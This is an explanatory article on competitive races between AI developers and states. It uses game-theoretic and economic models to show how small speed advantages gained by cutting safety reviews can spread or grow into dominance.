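# How AI developers race, and how a small advantage gained at the expense of safety can grow into dominance

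## What an AI race is and what makes a lead decisive

In an AI race, developers or states compete to reach some level of AI capability first because they expect a large reward for doing so. The developers are mostly companies that build general-purpose AI systems, and the reward may be revenue, prestige or military power. Testing and review take time, so a competitor can sometimes gain a small advantage by doing less of them. Researchers who study AI races ask whether such an advantage can grow into a lead that nobody else can close.

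In a hypothetical race, developers A and B start with equally capable models, equal budgets and equally good staff. At both companies, reviewers finish checking each new model for dangerous behaviour before the next round of development begins. A then drops the review, so its models improve 5% faster than B's. A now makes as much progress in 100 days as B makes in 105.

Dominance could follow in several steps. A finds the trade worthwhile because customers reward the earlier model and no accident happens. B sees A pulling ahead and considers dropping its own review. No regulator steps in, because no rule covers the review and a 5% difference in speed is hard to see from outside. A uses its better models to speed up its own research further. Eventually A is so far ahead that it can dictate terms to B, and perhaps to governments.

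Each step in this sequence can fail. A may spend more time repairing faults the review would have caught than it saved by skipping the review. B may make the same cut at once, which would remove A's advantage and leave both companies less safe. A regulator may make the review compulsory. B may learn A's methods faster than A finds new ones. Even a very large lead in AI may give A no power over a country with an army. Much depends on whether A's advantage lasts longer than B takes to copy it, and on whether feedback (being ahead makes A faster still) enlarges the lead in the meantime.

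### Safety cuts, efficiency gains and two ways to measure a lead

The safety-speed trade-off is how much faster a developer can move by spending less time, money or care on safety. For A it is the 5%. For another developer it might be zero, or negative if careful testing prevents expensive failures. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, state flatly that it is faster and easier to build artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans) without regard for safety. They cite only one unpublished paper from 2022 for this, so the size of the trade-off remains an open question.

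A's 5% is a safety-relevant advantage, meaning a gain in speed or cost that comes from a choice affecting safety. If A had instead kept its reviewers and rewritten its training software to run faster on the same chips, it would still improve 5% faster, but dangerous faults would be no more likely to reach customers. That would be an ordinary efficiency gain, with little reason to worry about B copying it.

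An outsider often cannot tell whether a developer has become more efficient or less safe, because customers and regulators see an earlier release or a lower price, which either change could explain. Some changes are hard to classify even from inside the company. Replacing A's human reviewers with an AI system that does the job in an hour makes A more efficient if the system catches as many faults as they did, and less safe if it catches fewer. Finding out may take years when serious faults are rare. If human review used to catch a serious fault in one of every 50 releases, A could make ten releases without any review and still have about a four-in-five chance that none contained such a fault.

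Measuring the finished model helps only a little. Unlike planes and missiles, AI "escapes easy counting", as Rendall and colleagues put it, and tests of its capabilities are imprecise and often measure the wrong thing. They are writing about governments trying to judge each other's strength, but a regulator who wants to know how far A is ahead, and why, faces much the same problem.

Two common measures of A's lead are the time lead and the ratio gap. The time lead is how much earlier A reaches a given level of capability than B. After the first year it is about 17 days, because A needs 348 days for what takes B 365. The ratio gap is A's capability divided by B's at the same moment. If B's capability doubles every year on some agreed scale, A's is about 3.5% higher at the end of the first year, a ratio gap of 1.035. The same time lead can correspond to very different ratio gaps, depending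 on how fast capability grows. If capability doubled every month, a 17-day lead would give a ratio gap of nearly 1.5.

### Why both developers may cut safety

Whether B follows A depends on what each company stands to gain. The payoffs below are invented, and only their order matters. A company does best when it alone drops the review and worst when only its rival drops it.

| | B keeps its review | B drops its review |
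|---|---|---|
| **A keeps its review** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 1, B gets 4 |
| **A drops its review** | A gets 4, B gets 1 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

If B keeps its review, A gets 4 by dropping its own and 3 by keeping it. If B drops its review, A gets 2 by dropping its own and 1 by keeping it. A therefore does better by dropping its review whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both drop their reviews and get 2 each, although both would prefer the 3 they would get if neither did. This outcome is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no player can gain by changing only their own. If A restored its review while B did not, A would fall from 2 to 1.

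Game theorists call a game with this structure a prisoner's dilemma. Writers disagree about whether it fits AI. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon for the American research organisation RAND, applies the model to AGI. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, rejects the comparison.

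The answer depends on how much a developer expects to lose from accidents that its own cut makes more likely. Suppose each dropped review adds a risk of disaster that takes 2 points from each company, whichever one causes the disaster. A developer that drops its review alone now gets 2 instead of 4, and its careful rival gets −1. If both drop their reviews, each gets −2. Keeping the review is now better whatever the rival does, since it brings 3 rather than 2 if the rival is careful and −1 rather than −2 if the rival is not. But if a developer expects to lose less than 1 point from its own cut, because an accident seems unlikely or would mainly hurt outsiders, it still does better by dropping the review, as in the original table. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), another RAND publication, adds shared dangers such as misuse and loss of control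 to a fuller model and concludes that they could create conditions for cooperation.

### Decisive strategic advantage

How hard a developer competes also depends on what it thinks the winner gets. The largest proposed prize is what the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) calls a decisive strategic advantage. A project has one when its technological and other advantages are "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination" (quoted in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?*, 2025). The project might choose not to use this advantage. If it did, it could establish what Bostrom calls a singleton, a single decision-making agency strong enough to solve all major global coordination problems.

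Market leadership is a far weaker position than a decisive advantage. A company that leads its market has more customers or revenue than its rivals, but the rivals can win customers back, and courts and tax authorities still have power over the leader. A very capable AI doesn't automatically give anyone a decisive advantage either. In *Superintelligence 7*, a summary and discussion of Bostrom's chapter, Katja Grace (2014) points out that the copies of one AI system could together outperform the rest of humanity without dominating it, because different people and organisations might control different copies. Grace regards this as the usual outcome with new technologies.

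According to Bostrom, a lead becomes decisive when the gap in capability is large enough, and the gap depends heavily on the speed of "takeoff", the passage from roughly human-level AI to something far beyond it. In the historical cases that Grace reports from Bostrom's book, leading projects were a few months to a few years ahead of the next. A follower six months behind would go through most of a ten-year takeoff alongside the leader, but if takeoff lasted six weeks, the leader would finish before the follower began. Bostrom also allows for an intermediate case in which the follower has already started its own takeoff, but progress accelerates so steeply that the leader is still vastly superior when it finishes. The gap narrows as ideas spread between projects, and a government may regulate the leader or confiscate its winnings.

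AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano raised the main objection in the same discussion. New technologies normally spread across the world, or at least across a wartime coalition, before a small group can exploit them alone. A small group also does research more slowly than everyone else combined, unless its technology makes up for its size. Christiano estimated that a team with a $1 billion budget would need roughly a 10,000-fold jump in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world, which he thought conceivable but unlikely. Even then, the team would have the equivalent of $10 trillion, a modest fraction of world output. A larger starting budget would reduce the jump needed, however. American companies now put hundreds of billions of dollars into data centres, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* (2026), and a project starting with $100 billion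 would need only a 100-fold jump to reach the same $10 trillion.

*Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (Kokotajlo, 2019) argues that a developer could become dominant without a sudden jump in progress. Several times in the past 300 years, it claims, the strongest nation could have conquered the world as it had been 30 years earlier. If AI made progress 10 times faster, a 3-year lead would be worth as much as those 30 years, and at 100 times faster, a lead of about 4 months would be enough. The leader could build this lead by keeping its own discoveries secret while using everything that others publish. This works only if leaks and spying do not speed up along with research. Kokotajlo later wrote that the argument contained a big mistake, so it is better read as describing a possibility than as evidence for it. *Decisive Economic Advantage*, by RAND researchers, describes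 an economic version in which feedback widens an early lead until the follower can no longer restore the balance.

Nuclear weapons are the usual test case for whether a lead is decisive. Kokotajlo notes that the Soviet Union needed four more years than the United States to build a bomb, even with spies inside the Manhattan Project. Those four years did not give the United States control of the world. The writer Dan Wang, whom Sam Roggeveen quotes in the Lowy Institute's *Is the development of AI really a "race"?*, expects something similar with AI. Chinese developers are behind, but not by years, so he thinks an American lead would have to be decisive immediately or it would not last. Roggeveen adds that being first mattered a great deal during the Second World War, when the bomb could settle a conflict already under way, but that how much coming second or third mattered in the Cold War is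 less clear. The same time lead may therefore matter far more in a war than in peacetime.

### The competitors, and the dispute over the word "race"

At the end of 2026, the main American competitors are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, xAI and Meta. The leading Chinese developers include DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Zhipu AI. The United States and China also compete as states, through subsidies, military purchases and American limits on exports of advanced chips. It is unclear what any of them would have to do to win. International Business Times' October 2026 article *OpenAI vs Anthropic vs Gemini vs Grok* found that none of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI had defined "winning", and their leaders had publicly agreed in September that the pace should slow.

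Some scholars object that talk of an AI race helps to create one. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) argued in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* that the story of a race is dangerous as well as the race itself, because either could encourage developers to cut corners on safety or make conflict more likely. In a later essay, which Rendall and colleagues quote, Ó hÉigeartaigh concludes that "US-associated actors" have almost entirely constructed the picture of a China racing towards superintelligence and lasting dominance.

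A fair amount of evidence supports this. Transformer reports that China's AI+ Initiative, its most comprehensive national AI plan, does not mention AGI, and that the government has made no concerted move to centralise computing power, which a state-led AGI project would probably need. The Chinese developer Zhipu AI had raised about $2 billion in total, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI. American companies have found the story useful. When California considered a bill that would have required safety testing of powerful models, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz funded a campaign website warning that the bill would let China take the lead. The story also seems to have made safety harder to promote in China. At a conference in Shanghai in 2025, a Chinese participant said that the new American AI plan, which opens by declaring a race for global dominance, had made it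 much harder for people in China to argue for safety guardrails.

This evidence has limits. One of Ó hÉigeartaigh's co-authors wrote the Transformer article, so the two are not independent sources. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI, and a secret programme could exist alongside the public plans. Rendall and colleagues, who broadly agree with Ó hÉigeartaigh, say only that China does not appear to be racing "at any rate in public".

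The best reply to the objection is that it applies mainly to states. Writing with Kristy Loke in The Wire China, Ó hÉigeartaigh accepts that there is a race to AGI, but says it is between American companies, with China as the justification. The example of A and B requires only a race between companies. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh had also conceded in 2018 that the rhetoric reflected real changes, such as companies competing for a small pool of researchers. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019) held that a race had long been established "in concrete practice".

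A race that began as a story can also become real, as the game with shared disasters shows. In that game, each developer kept its review whatever the other did. Now suppose both come to believe that falling behind means permanent defeat, so a careful developer with a careless rival expects −3 instead of −1. Each will still keep its review if it expects the other to, because 3 is better than 2. But if it expects the other to drop the review, it will drop its own, because −2 is better than −3. The game now has two Nash equilibria, one where both are careful and one where neither is, and which one they reach depends on what each expects the other to do. Rendall and colleagues fear that China may feel compelled to race in this way if it becomes convinced that the United States is already racing.

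## When it pays a developer to trade safety for speed

In the game between A and B, each developer could only keep its review or drop it, but a real developer can cut safety by degrees. How much cutting is in its interest depends on how close its rivals are, how much it would mind losing to them, and how far each cut advances it in the race. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) combines these quantities in one model, and several later models extend it or reverse some of its results.

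### The Armstrong-Bostrom-Shulman model

In the model, n teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely. Each team also chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (full precautions). A team's score is c − s, and the team with the highest score finishes first. The winning team's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster that hurts every team equally.

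A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 1 − e if a rival's AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster, where e is the enmity between teams. A team does not care who wins when e = 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster when e = 1.

The size of μ determines how far a team can make up for lower capability by skipping precautions. Abandoning all precautions adds 1 to a team's score. When μ = 1, that is enough to bring the least capable team possible level with the most capable one, if the stronger team takes full precautions. When μ = 20, it closes only a twentieth of the gap between them.

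Armstrong and colleagues begin with the case where no team knows any team's capability, including its own. They thought this was close to the state of AI research at the time, since nobody knew how hard AI would be to build or which approach would work. The teams are then all in the same position, so in equilibrium they choose the same safety level s, and each of the n teams wins with probability 1/n.

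Suppose one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning in a rival's place is worth e × s, because the AI works with probability s and the team then gets 1 instead of 1 − e. The expected gain is therefore ε × es/μ. On the other side, the team might have won anyway, with probability 1/n, and in that case its AI is now less likely to work by ε. The expected loss is ε/n. If the gain is larger than the loss, the team will cut further, and if it is smaller, the team will restore some of its precautions. In equilibrium the two are equal:

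es/μ = 1/n, so s = μ/(en).

The teams take less than full precautions when μ is less than en, and full precautions when μ is larger. With μ = 1 and e = 1, two teams choose a safety level of s = 1/2, and the risk of disaster is 50%. Five teams choose s = 1/5, and the risk is 80%. Extra teams raise the risk because they leave each team's gain from cutting safety unchanged but shrink its loss, since a team that will probably be beaten anyway rarely suffers from its own carelessness.

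Now suppose each team knows its own capability, x, but not its rivals'. It weighs the same gain and loss, but its chance of winning depends on x. In equilibrium it chooses s = x/(en − e + 1), up to the maximum of 1, so stronger teams are more careful. With two teams and e = 1, each team's safety is half its capability. The overall risk is the average of 1 − s over the winner's possible capabilities, which is 67% when μ = 1.

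If every team knows the others' capabilities, the outcome depends only on the leader's margin over the second team, Δ. To overtake a leader with safety s, the second team must cut its own safety to slightly below s − Δ, so its AI would work with probability about s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is (1 − e)s, where e is enmity. It has no reason to overtake as long as s − Δ is no greater than (1 − e)s, which means s is no greater than Δ/e. The leader can therefore set its safety as high as its lead divided by enmity without being overtaken.

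Suppose A leads B by 0.1 and enmity, e, is 1. If A chose a safety level of 0.6, B could win by setting its own just below 0.5, with almost an even chance that its AI would work. B would much prefer this to A's success, which is worth nothing to it. A can stop B only by cutting its own safety to 0.1, which means a 90% risk of disaster. With a lead of 0.5, A could keep its safety at 0.5. If e were 0.5, A could double these safety levels, to 0.2 with a lead of 0.1 and to 1, or full precautions, with a lead of 0.5.

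The average lead is a third of μ with two teams and a sixth with five, because a larger field has more teams near the top. The table gives the overall risk of disaster for several cases.

| Teams | Enmity (e) | μ | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
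| 2 | 1 | 20 | 0% | 0.3% | 4.9% |

The important result is how these percentages change from case to case. The percentages themselves are not forecasts, because they depend on the assumption that an AI built without precautions always causes a disaster, and on values of e and μ that nobody has measured.

The μ = 20 case is the most relevant to small advantages such as A's 5%. Carelessness gains a team very little in this case, and the leader takes full precautions in most races. But if the leader is only 0.1 ahead, it still cuts its safety to 0.1, just as it would with μ = 1. When all capabilities are public, the top two teams are within 1 point of each other in about one race in ten, and roughly half of those races end in disaster. So when two developers are almost level, cutting safety can still benefit them even if it hardly affects speed.

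### Why more information can raise the risk

In the model, teams that know nothing about capabilities are always at least as safe as teams that know something, because they cannot tell whether cutting safety would decide the race. Once teams know their own capability, the weak ones gamble by cutting safety. This does limited damage when μ is large, because a weak team wins only if all its rivals are weak too. If teams can also see each other's capabilities, there is danger whenever the top two are close, however capable they are. A close race at the top is far more common than a field in which every team is weak, which is why the risk in the last case rises from 0.3% to 4.9%.

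Public information can also make a race safer. With two teams, μ = 1 and e = 0.5, the risk is 42% when capabilities are public and 56% when teams know only their own. A leader who can see that it is 0.5 ahead takes full precautions. If it could not see its rival's capability, even the strongest possible team would choose a safety level of only two thirds, because the rival might be nearly as capable.

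The result also depends on the highest score always winning. In real research, a weaker team sometimes wins by luck. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck to a race between two states through a number m, called decisiveness. A state's chance of winning is exp(mk) divided by the sum of exp(mk) for both states, where k is each state's score. At m = 0, each state has a 50% chance. A state with a score 0.1 higher than its rival's wins about 65% of the time at m = 6 and about 99% at m = 50. As m grows without limit, the leader's safety approaches Δ/e, where e is enmity, as in the original model.

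Luck makes safety cuts less attractive, because a small gain in speed no longer decides the race. The effect is strongest when capabilities are public, because the danger then comes mainly from cuts by two closely matched states. In a simulation with e = 0.9 and μ = 1.44, Emery-Xu and colleagues found public information riskier than private information only when decisiveness, m, was above about 6. They suggest that decisiveness is low early in a technology's development, when nobody knows what will work, and rises as the remaining steps become clear. If so, openness about capabilities would be safest early on and grow more dangerous as the technology nears completion.

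In their historical examples, secrecy worsened one race, while public information spurred another. In 1957 the Soviet Union exaggerated its stock of long-range missiles, and the US Air Force privately concluded that the Soviets were far ahead. The United States built missiles quickly in response. When it discovered the truth in 1961, it had about 40 and the Soviet Union had 4. The Soviet launch of Sputnik in October 1957 was public and showed that the two countries were close in space technology, and President Eisenhower then gave priority to a delayed American satellite project. These cases illustrate the model but hardly test it, because Emery-Xu and colleagues chose them to fit, and the number of missiles a country builds does not measure how much safety it gave up to build them.

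Two models give further reasons to doubt that secrecy is safer. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies two firms that choose how fast to advance while safety knowledge improves at a steady rate. The firms find it harder to keep to a slow pace if each can hide its progress until it deploys a system. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), laboratories that publish all their capability findings at once slow to the pace they would have chosen jointly, since none of them can get ahead.

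These results are compatible with those of Armstrong and colleagues because they concern different kinds of information. In the 2013 model, a team learns how good its rival is but gains nothing it can use. In Gan's case, it receives the rival's methods, which removes the rival's lead. A benchmark score provides the first kind of information and openly published training methods provide the second, so it makes little sense to ask whether "transparency" in general makes a race safer. Gan adds that real publication comes late, leaves things out and also reaches foreign rivals.

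### Losers can cause disasters too

In the 2013 model, only the winner's precautions matter. That assumption would be reasonable if the first powerful AI ended the race at once. But if several developers test or sell dangerous systems during the race, a loser can also cause the disaster.

In Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, overall safety can depend partly on the loser's precautions. With two states, no information, μ = 1, e = 1 and no luck, each state chooses a safety level of 0.5 when only the winner's precautions count, but 0.25 when both states' precautions count equally. The risk of disaster rises from 50% to 75%. Each state's precautions still slow it down just as much, but half their benefit now goes to its rival if the rival wins, and a state with e = 1 puts no value on that benefit.

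*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) models a market in which every developer ends up with a product, all the products compete, and the least restrained developer determines the risk for everyone. A developer that is more careful than its most reckless rival loses customers without making anyone safer, so in equilibrium all developers choose the same level of restraint. The developer that values winning most determines what that level can be. There is always an equilibrium in which every developer is totally reckless.

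Polborn's best equilibrium can still be very dangerous. Suppose a catastrophe would be ten times as bad as winning would be good, and a developer with one equal rival could raise its chance of winning from 50% to 57% by loosening its restrictions by 1%. In Polborn's numerical example, where risk rises in proportion to looseness, the probability of catastrophe is then 42%. If the same 1% raised the chance of winning only to 50.7%, the probability of catastrophe would be about 7%. The developers fear catastrophe equally in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from how much business a slightly stronger product wins.

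In Polborn's model, adding competitors makes the race safer. With the more sensitive contest, the risk falls from 42% with two developers to 32% with five and 21% with ten. In the 2013 model, a team's carelessness harms it only if it wins, so each extra rival reduces the harm it can expect from being careless. In Polborn's model, a careless developer can destroy itself and everyone else whether or not it wins. An extra rival doesn't reduce that danger, but it does make a slightly stronger product less likely to win.

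A year later, Polborn and two co-authors reached the opposite conclusion in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026). In their model, firms divide limited resources between speed and safety. When a fixed pool of resources is split among more firms, more of it goes into speed and the risk of disaster rises. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but it can make AGI safer or more dangerous, depending on whether the number of firms is above or below a critical level. UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three work, explains that in a market with few firms, extra resources may allow a developer to put more into safety as well as speed.

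Nobody can say from theory alone whether merging two AI companies would make the race safer. That depends on whether the companies that fall behind remain dangerous, and on what the merged company would do with its combined staff and computers.

### Who bears the harm, and whether care always costs speed

The 2013 model also assumes that a disaster is equally bad for every team. Emery-Xu and colleagues let states differ in how much they care about avoiding one. A state that cares less takes fewer precautions, and its more careful rival then cuts its own to keep up, which can make the whole race more dangerous.

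A firm also has less reason to stay out of the race if a disaster would hit everyone. In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, once there are enough firms, they keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. A firm that withdrew would still suffer from a rival's disaster, and would give up its own chance of winning. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, a 2025 paper on the timing of investment, finds a similar "suicide region" in which firms deploy as fast as they can even though they expect to lose by it. It proposes making firms legally liable for harm, so that a firm that deploys unsafely loses more than its rivals do.

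Most of the people an AI disaster would hurt are not competing to build AI. Even if the developers agreed on the speed that suited them best, they would weigh only their own losses, so the public might still want them to go slower.

Gan tries to separate a laboratory's wish to win from its disregard for the harm it does to other laboratories. In a scenario with three laboratories, each chooses what share of its computing power to spend on making AI more capable. When they race, they go from AI that automates programming to AI that surpasses human scientists in 18 months, with a 75% risk of catastrophe. If one rule set the same share for all three in their joint interest, they would take 69 months and the risk would be about 4%. Gan attributes 65% of the difference in risk to the competition to win, which is the average of two methods of calculation.

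That figure depends heavily on Gan's assumption that racing laboratories spend half their computing power on capability research. Gan calculates how much of that share could come from impatience and disregard for others, and attributes the rest to the contest. The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting organisation. The calculation shows how strong the desire to win would have to be to explain such a fast race, but it isn't independent evidence that the desire is that strong.

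All these models assume that precautions slow a developer down or weaken its product. Some precautions do neither, because they prevent expensive failures or win customers' trust, and a selfish developer would adopt them without any agreement or regulation. The models apply to the remaining precautions, which make the public safer but leave the developer worse off. If there are few of these, μ is large and developers gain little from carelessness, except when they are nearly tied.

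### When safety research increases the risk

In the 2013 model, safety research makes a race less dangerous if it makes precautions quicker. Halving the speed lost to precautions has the same effect as doubling μ. With two teams and e = 1, raising μ from 1 to 2 reduces the risk from 50% to zero when the teams know nothing, and from 67% to 42% when they know everything.

Research that makes careless AI development less dangerous can raise the overall risk of disaster. Suppose an AI built with no precautions causes a disaster 80% of the time instead of always, while precautions slow development as much as before. For two teams with no information, μ = 1 and e = 1, the same balance of gain and loss now leads to a safety level of 0.25 instead of 0.5, and the risk of disaster rises from 50% to 60%. If careless development caused a disaster two thirds of the time, the teams would take no precautions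 and the risk would be 67%. Further research would reduce the risk only below that point, because the teams would have no precautions left to drop.

Economists call this risk compensation. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a preliminary draft, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) find it in a race that lasts for many rounds instead of a single moment. Two states learn about a dangerous technology through three levels of knowledge. In each round, a state can deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, deploy a weaker version that it understands better, or wait. The most powerful version is more likely to win the race and more likely to cause a disaster. The danger disappears at the highest level of knowledge, so states have a reason to be patient.

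In one example, enmity is 0.3 and one state starts ahead. The weaker version carries a 5% risk of disaster each time a state deploys it. If the most powerful version carries a risk above about 20%, both states wait as long as one is ahead, and if the follower catches up, they deploy only the weaker version. If the risk is below about 17%, they deploy the most powerful version at every stage. So if safety researchers reduce the most powerful version's risk from 21% to 16% and the other settings stay the same, the chance that the race ends in disaster rises from about 4% to about 17%, even though the states settle on the safest equilibrium available to them.

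From 16% down, further improvements do reduce the overall risk. Risk compensation is also not a danger in every race. Bitter rivals may already be deploying the most dangerous version they have, so making that version safer helps. Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers could sometimes do more good by improving the weaker version, or by waiting to share their results until the powerful version is much safer. To do either, researchers would need to know roughly where the thresholds lie, and no one knows this for AI.

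In the 2013 model with public information, a race is most dangerous when two teams are level. Stafford and colleagues allow developers to wait, and find that a race can be more dangerous when one is behind. If enmity is low, or the follower's technology is too weak to give it much chance of winning, the follower waits and the race is fairly safe. But if the follower badly wants to win and its technology might just be good enough, it deploys its best technology without understanding it well. Once it has caught up, it can get the same performance from a technology it understands better, so it takes less risk.

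For A and B, this means that a slightly larger lead for A could make B either more careful, if B gives up a race it cannot win, or more reckless, if B gambles because it might still win. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an exploratory analysis of a laboratory race between paired players. Those who fell behind seem to have gambled, as they were more likely to choose the unsafe option.

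## How rivals respond to a faster competitor

When developer A drops its safety review and begins to pull ahead, its rival B can give up, drop its own review too, or take a bigger risk than A to try to overtake it. B's choice depends largely on whether it can still hope to get ahead.

### When a small lead makes a rival give up

A tiny head start can be enough to end a race, as Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues (1983) showed in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*. In their model, two firms compete for one patent. Research costs each firm the same amount per day, and a firm's daily chance of making the discovery rises the longer it has been doing research. Neither firm can speed up. A firm working alone would expect a profit, but if both carried on until one made the discovery, both would expect a loss.

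Suppose two firms are racing for a patent, and firm 1 starts a day before firm 2. Experience makes success more likely, so carrying on becomes more attractive the longer a firm has been at it. Eventually firm 1 would expect a profit from carrying on even against a rival that never quits. Firm 2 is still a day short of that point, so it has to quit. Both firms can work this out in advance. Firm 2's chance of a discovery before that day would be too small to justify the cost, so it quits at the start. Economists call this preemption, and it happens even though firm 2 would have been almost as likely as firm 1 to win the patent if both had stayed in.

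The result depends on firm 2 being unable to leapfrog firm 1, meaning to overtake it in accumulated progress. Fudenberg and colleagues also consider a race in which a firm must make a preliminary invention before it can work on the patentable design. In that race, a lucky follower can make the preliminary invention first, and the old leader may then quit. The follower competes if its chance of getting ahead this way is good enough.

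A follower can also leapfrog a leader that is slow to notice what the follower is doing. Suppose a patent worth 100 goes to the first firm to complete a fixed number of steps. In each period, a firm can take one step at a cost of 8, take two steps at a cost of 20, or quit, and it sees its rival's choice only afterwards. If both finish in the same period, the firm that has taken more steps in total gets the patent. If their totals are equal, each has an even chance of getting it.

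A has one step left and B has two. If B expected A to take a single step, B would take two and tie, gaining 30 because a tie is worth 50 and the double step costs 20. If A expected B to do that, A would take two steps itself and win outright. But if B expected A to take two steps, it would quit, and A could then save money by taking only one. Both firms therefore randomize in equilibrium. A takes the double step 60% of the time. B quits 76% of the time and otherwise tries to catch up, with a 40% chance of a tie, which is just enough to cover its costs. If the patent were worth 200, A would take the double step 80% of the time.

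If B were two or more steps behind, it would certainly quit, and A would carry on at the cheaper pace. The longer A takes to notice B's progress, the further behind B can be and still compete. If the firms saw each other's progress twice as often, B would give up at half the distance. With no delay, the smallest lead would again be decisive.

A race tends to be most intense when it is close, as long as both firms stay in. *Racing with Uncertainty* (Harris and Vickers, 1987) found that the leader tries harder than the follower and that both try harder as the gap between them shrinks. *Dynamic R&D Competition* (Grossman and Shapiro, 1987) found much the same in a two-stage patent race, where both firms work harder if the follower catches up. Since the leader tries harder, it also tends to draw further ahead, which economists call increasing dominance. In *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a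 Race* (Harris and Vickers, 1985), however, the eventual winner often behaves exactly as if it had no rivals, and competition affects it only in the first stage, if at all.

AI developers do not fit the conditions for preemption well. They sell products throughout the race, so finishing second can still be profitable. Their research has many stages and leaves plenty of room for luck, and they do not show each other their unreleased models. A lead of 17 days is therefore unlikely to make B quit. A developer that would go bankrupt unless it came first might quit much earlier.

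In these patent models, effort means spending money, which endangers nobody. But if an AI developer's extra effort includes skipping safety checks, danger would also be greatest when the race is close, as it was in Armstrong and colleagues' model when information was public.

### When a follower gambles

A follower that cannot catch up by ordinary effort may still catch up by luck. *Hail Mary Pass* (2023) models contests in which competitors can make risky moves. A follower that is not far behind stays in the contest because one such move might bring it level. If the results of these moves were certain, even the slightest lead would end the contest, as it does in the patent race without leapfrogging.

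A risky option can prolong a race that would otherwise have ended. In a patent race, this mostly costs the firms money. In an AI race, the risky option might be releasing a system nobody has tested properly, and outsiders would share the consequences if the gamble failed. Stafford and colleagues found the same pattern in their model of states deploying dangerous technology.

### How unsafe development spreads by copying

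B may also just copy what seems to work for A. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019; journal version 2020) studied this kind of copying with evolutionary game theory, in which players imitate whoever earns more instead of calculating the best strategy.

In one model, developers race in pairs over a number of rounds for a large prize. A safe developer pays a small cost in every round for its precautions. An unsafe developer avoids this cost and moves s times as fast, but with probability p it suffers a setback that wipes out everything it has earned. Two developers that finish together share the prize. Developers also earn a little from their products along the way, and an unsafe developer may be caught and lose its income for that round.

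Suppose the prize is 10,000, a safe developer needs 100 rounds, unsafe development is 1.5 times as fast, and the risk of a setback is 60%. The table shows a developer's average earnings per round, excluding the small sums it earns from its products.

| | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer is safe** | 50 | 0 |
| **Developer is unsafe** | 60 | 30 |

An unsafe developer with a safe rival wins the whole prize in 67 rounds, which comes to 150 per round. It has a 40% chance of keeping the prize, so its average payoff is 60 per round. Two unsafe developers also finish in 67 rounds, but each gets half the prize.

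In a population of developers that is half safe and half unsafe, the safe ones earn 25 on average and the unsafe ones 45. From time to time a developer compares its earnings with another's and may switch to the other's strategy. The more the other earns by comparison, the more likely it is to switch. At the strength of imitation that Han and colleagues mostly use, a safe developer switches 88% of the time when it compares itself with an unsafe one, while an unsafe developer switches only 12% of the time when it compares itself with a safe one. Unsafe development spreads until everyone has adopted it. Each developer then earns 30, although each would earn 50 if all were safe.

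More generally, developers earn more when all are safe than when all are unsafe if the risk p is above 1 − 1/s. Two unsafe developers finish s times as fast as two safe ones, but each keeps its winnings with probability only 1 − p, so they earn less when s(1 − p) is below 1. However, unsafe development tends to spread as long as p is below 1 − 1/(3s). The 3 appears because, when half the developers are unsafe, an unsafe developer wins three times as large a share of the prizes as a safe one, before counting speed and setbacks. It beats every safe rival and ties with every unsafe one, while a safe developer ties with safe rivals and loses to unsafe ones.

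With s = 1.5, the practice that spreads is not the one that is best for everyone when the risk is between 33% and 78%. For A's 5% gain in speed, s is 1.05 and the range is 5% to 68%. A tiny gain in speed can therefore spread a very dangerous practice. This is because whoever finishes first in the model wins the whole prize, however small the margin, as in Armstrong and colleagues' race between teams.

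In the upper part of the range, a single unsafe developer earns less than its safe rivals. At a risk of 70% with s = 1.5, it would earn 45 per round while they earn 50. But if about 18% of developers became unsafe, by accident or as an experiment, they would start to earn more than the safe ones, and the rest would follow. An industry can therefore stay safe for a long time and still become unsafe after a few defections.

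Threatening to copy an unsafe rival does not stop it from winning a short race. Han and colleagues include a strategy that starts safe and then copies the rival's previous move. An unsafe rival gains a small lead in the first round, and copying it from then on does not win the lead back. Adding teams makes an unsafe win more likely, because a larger group is more likely to include at least one unsafe developer, which then wins.

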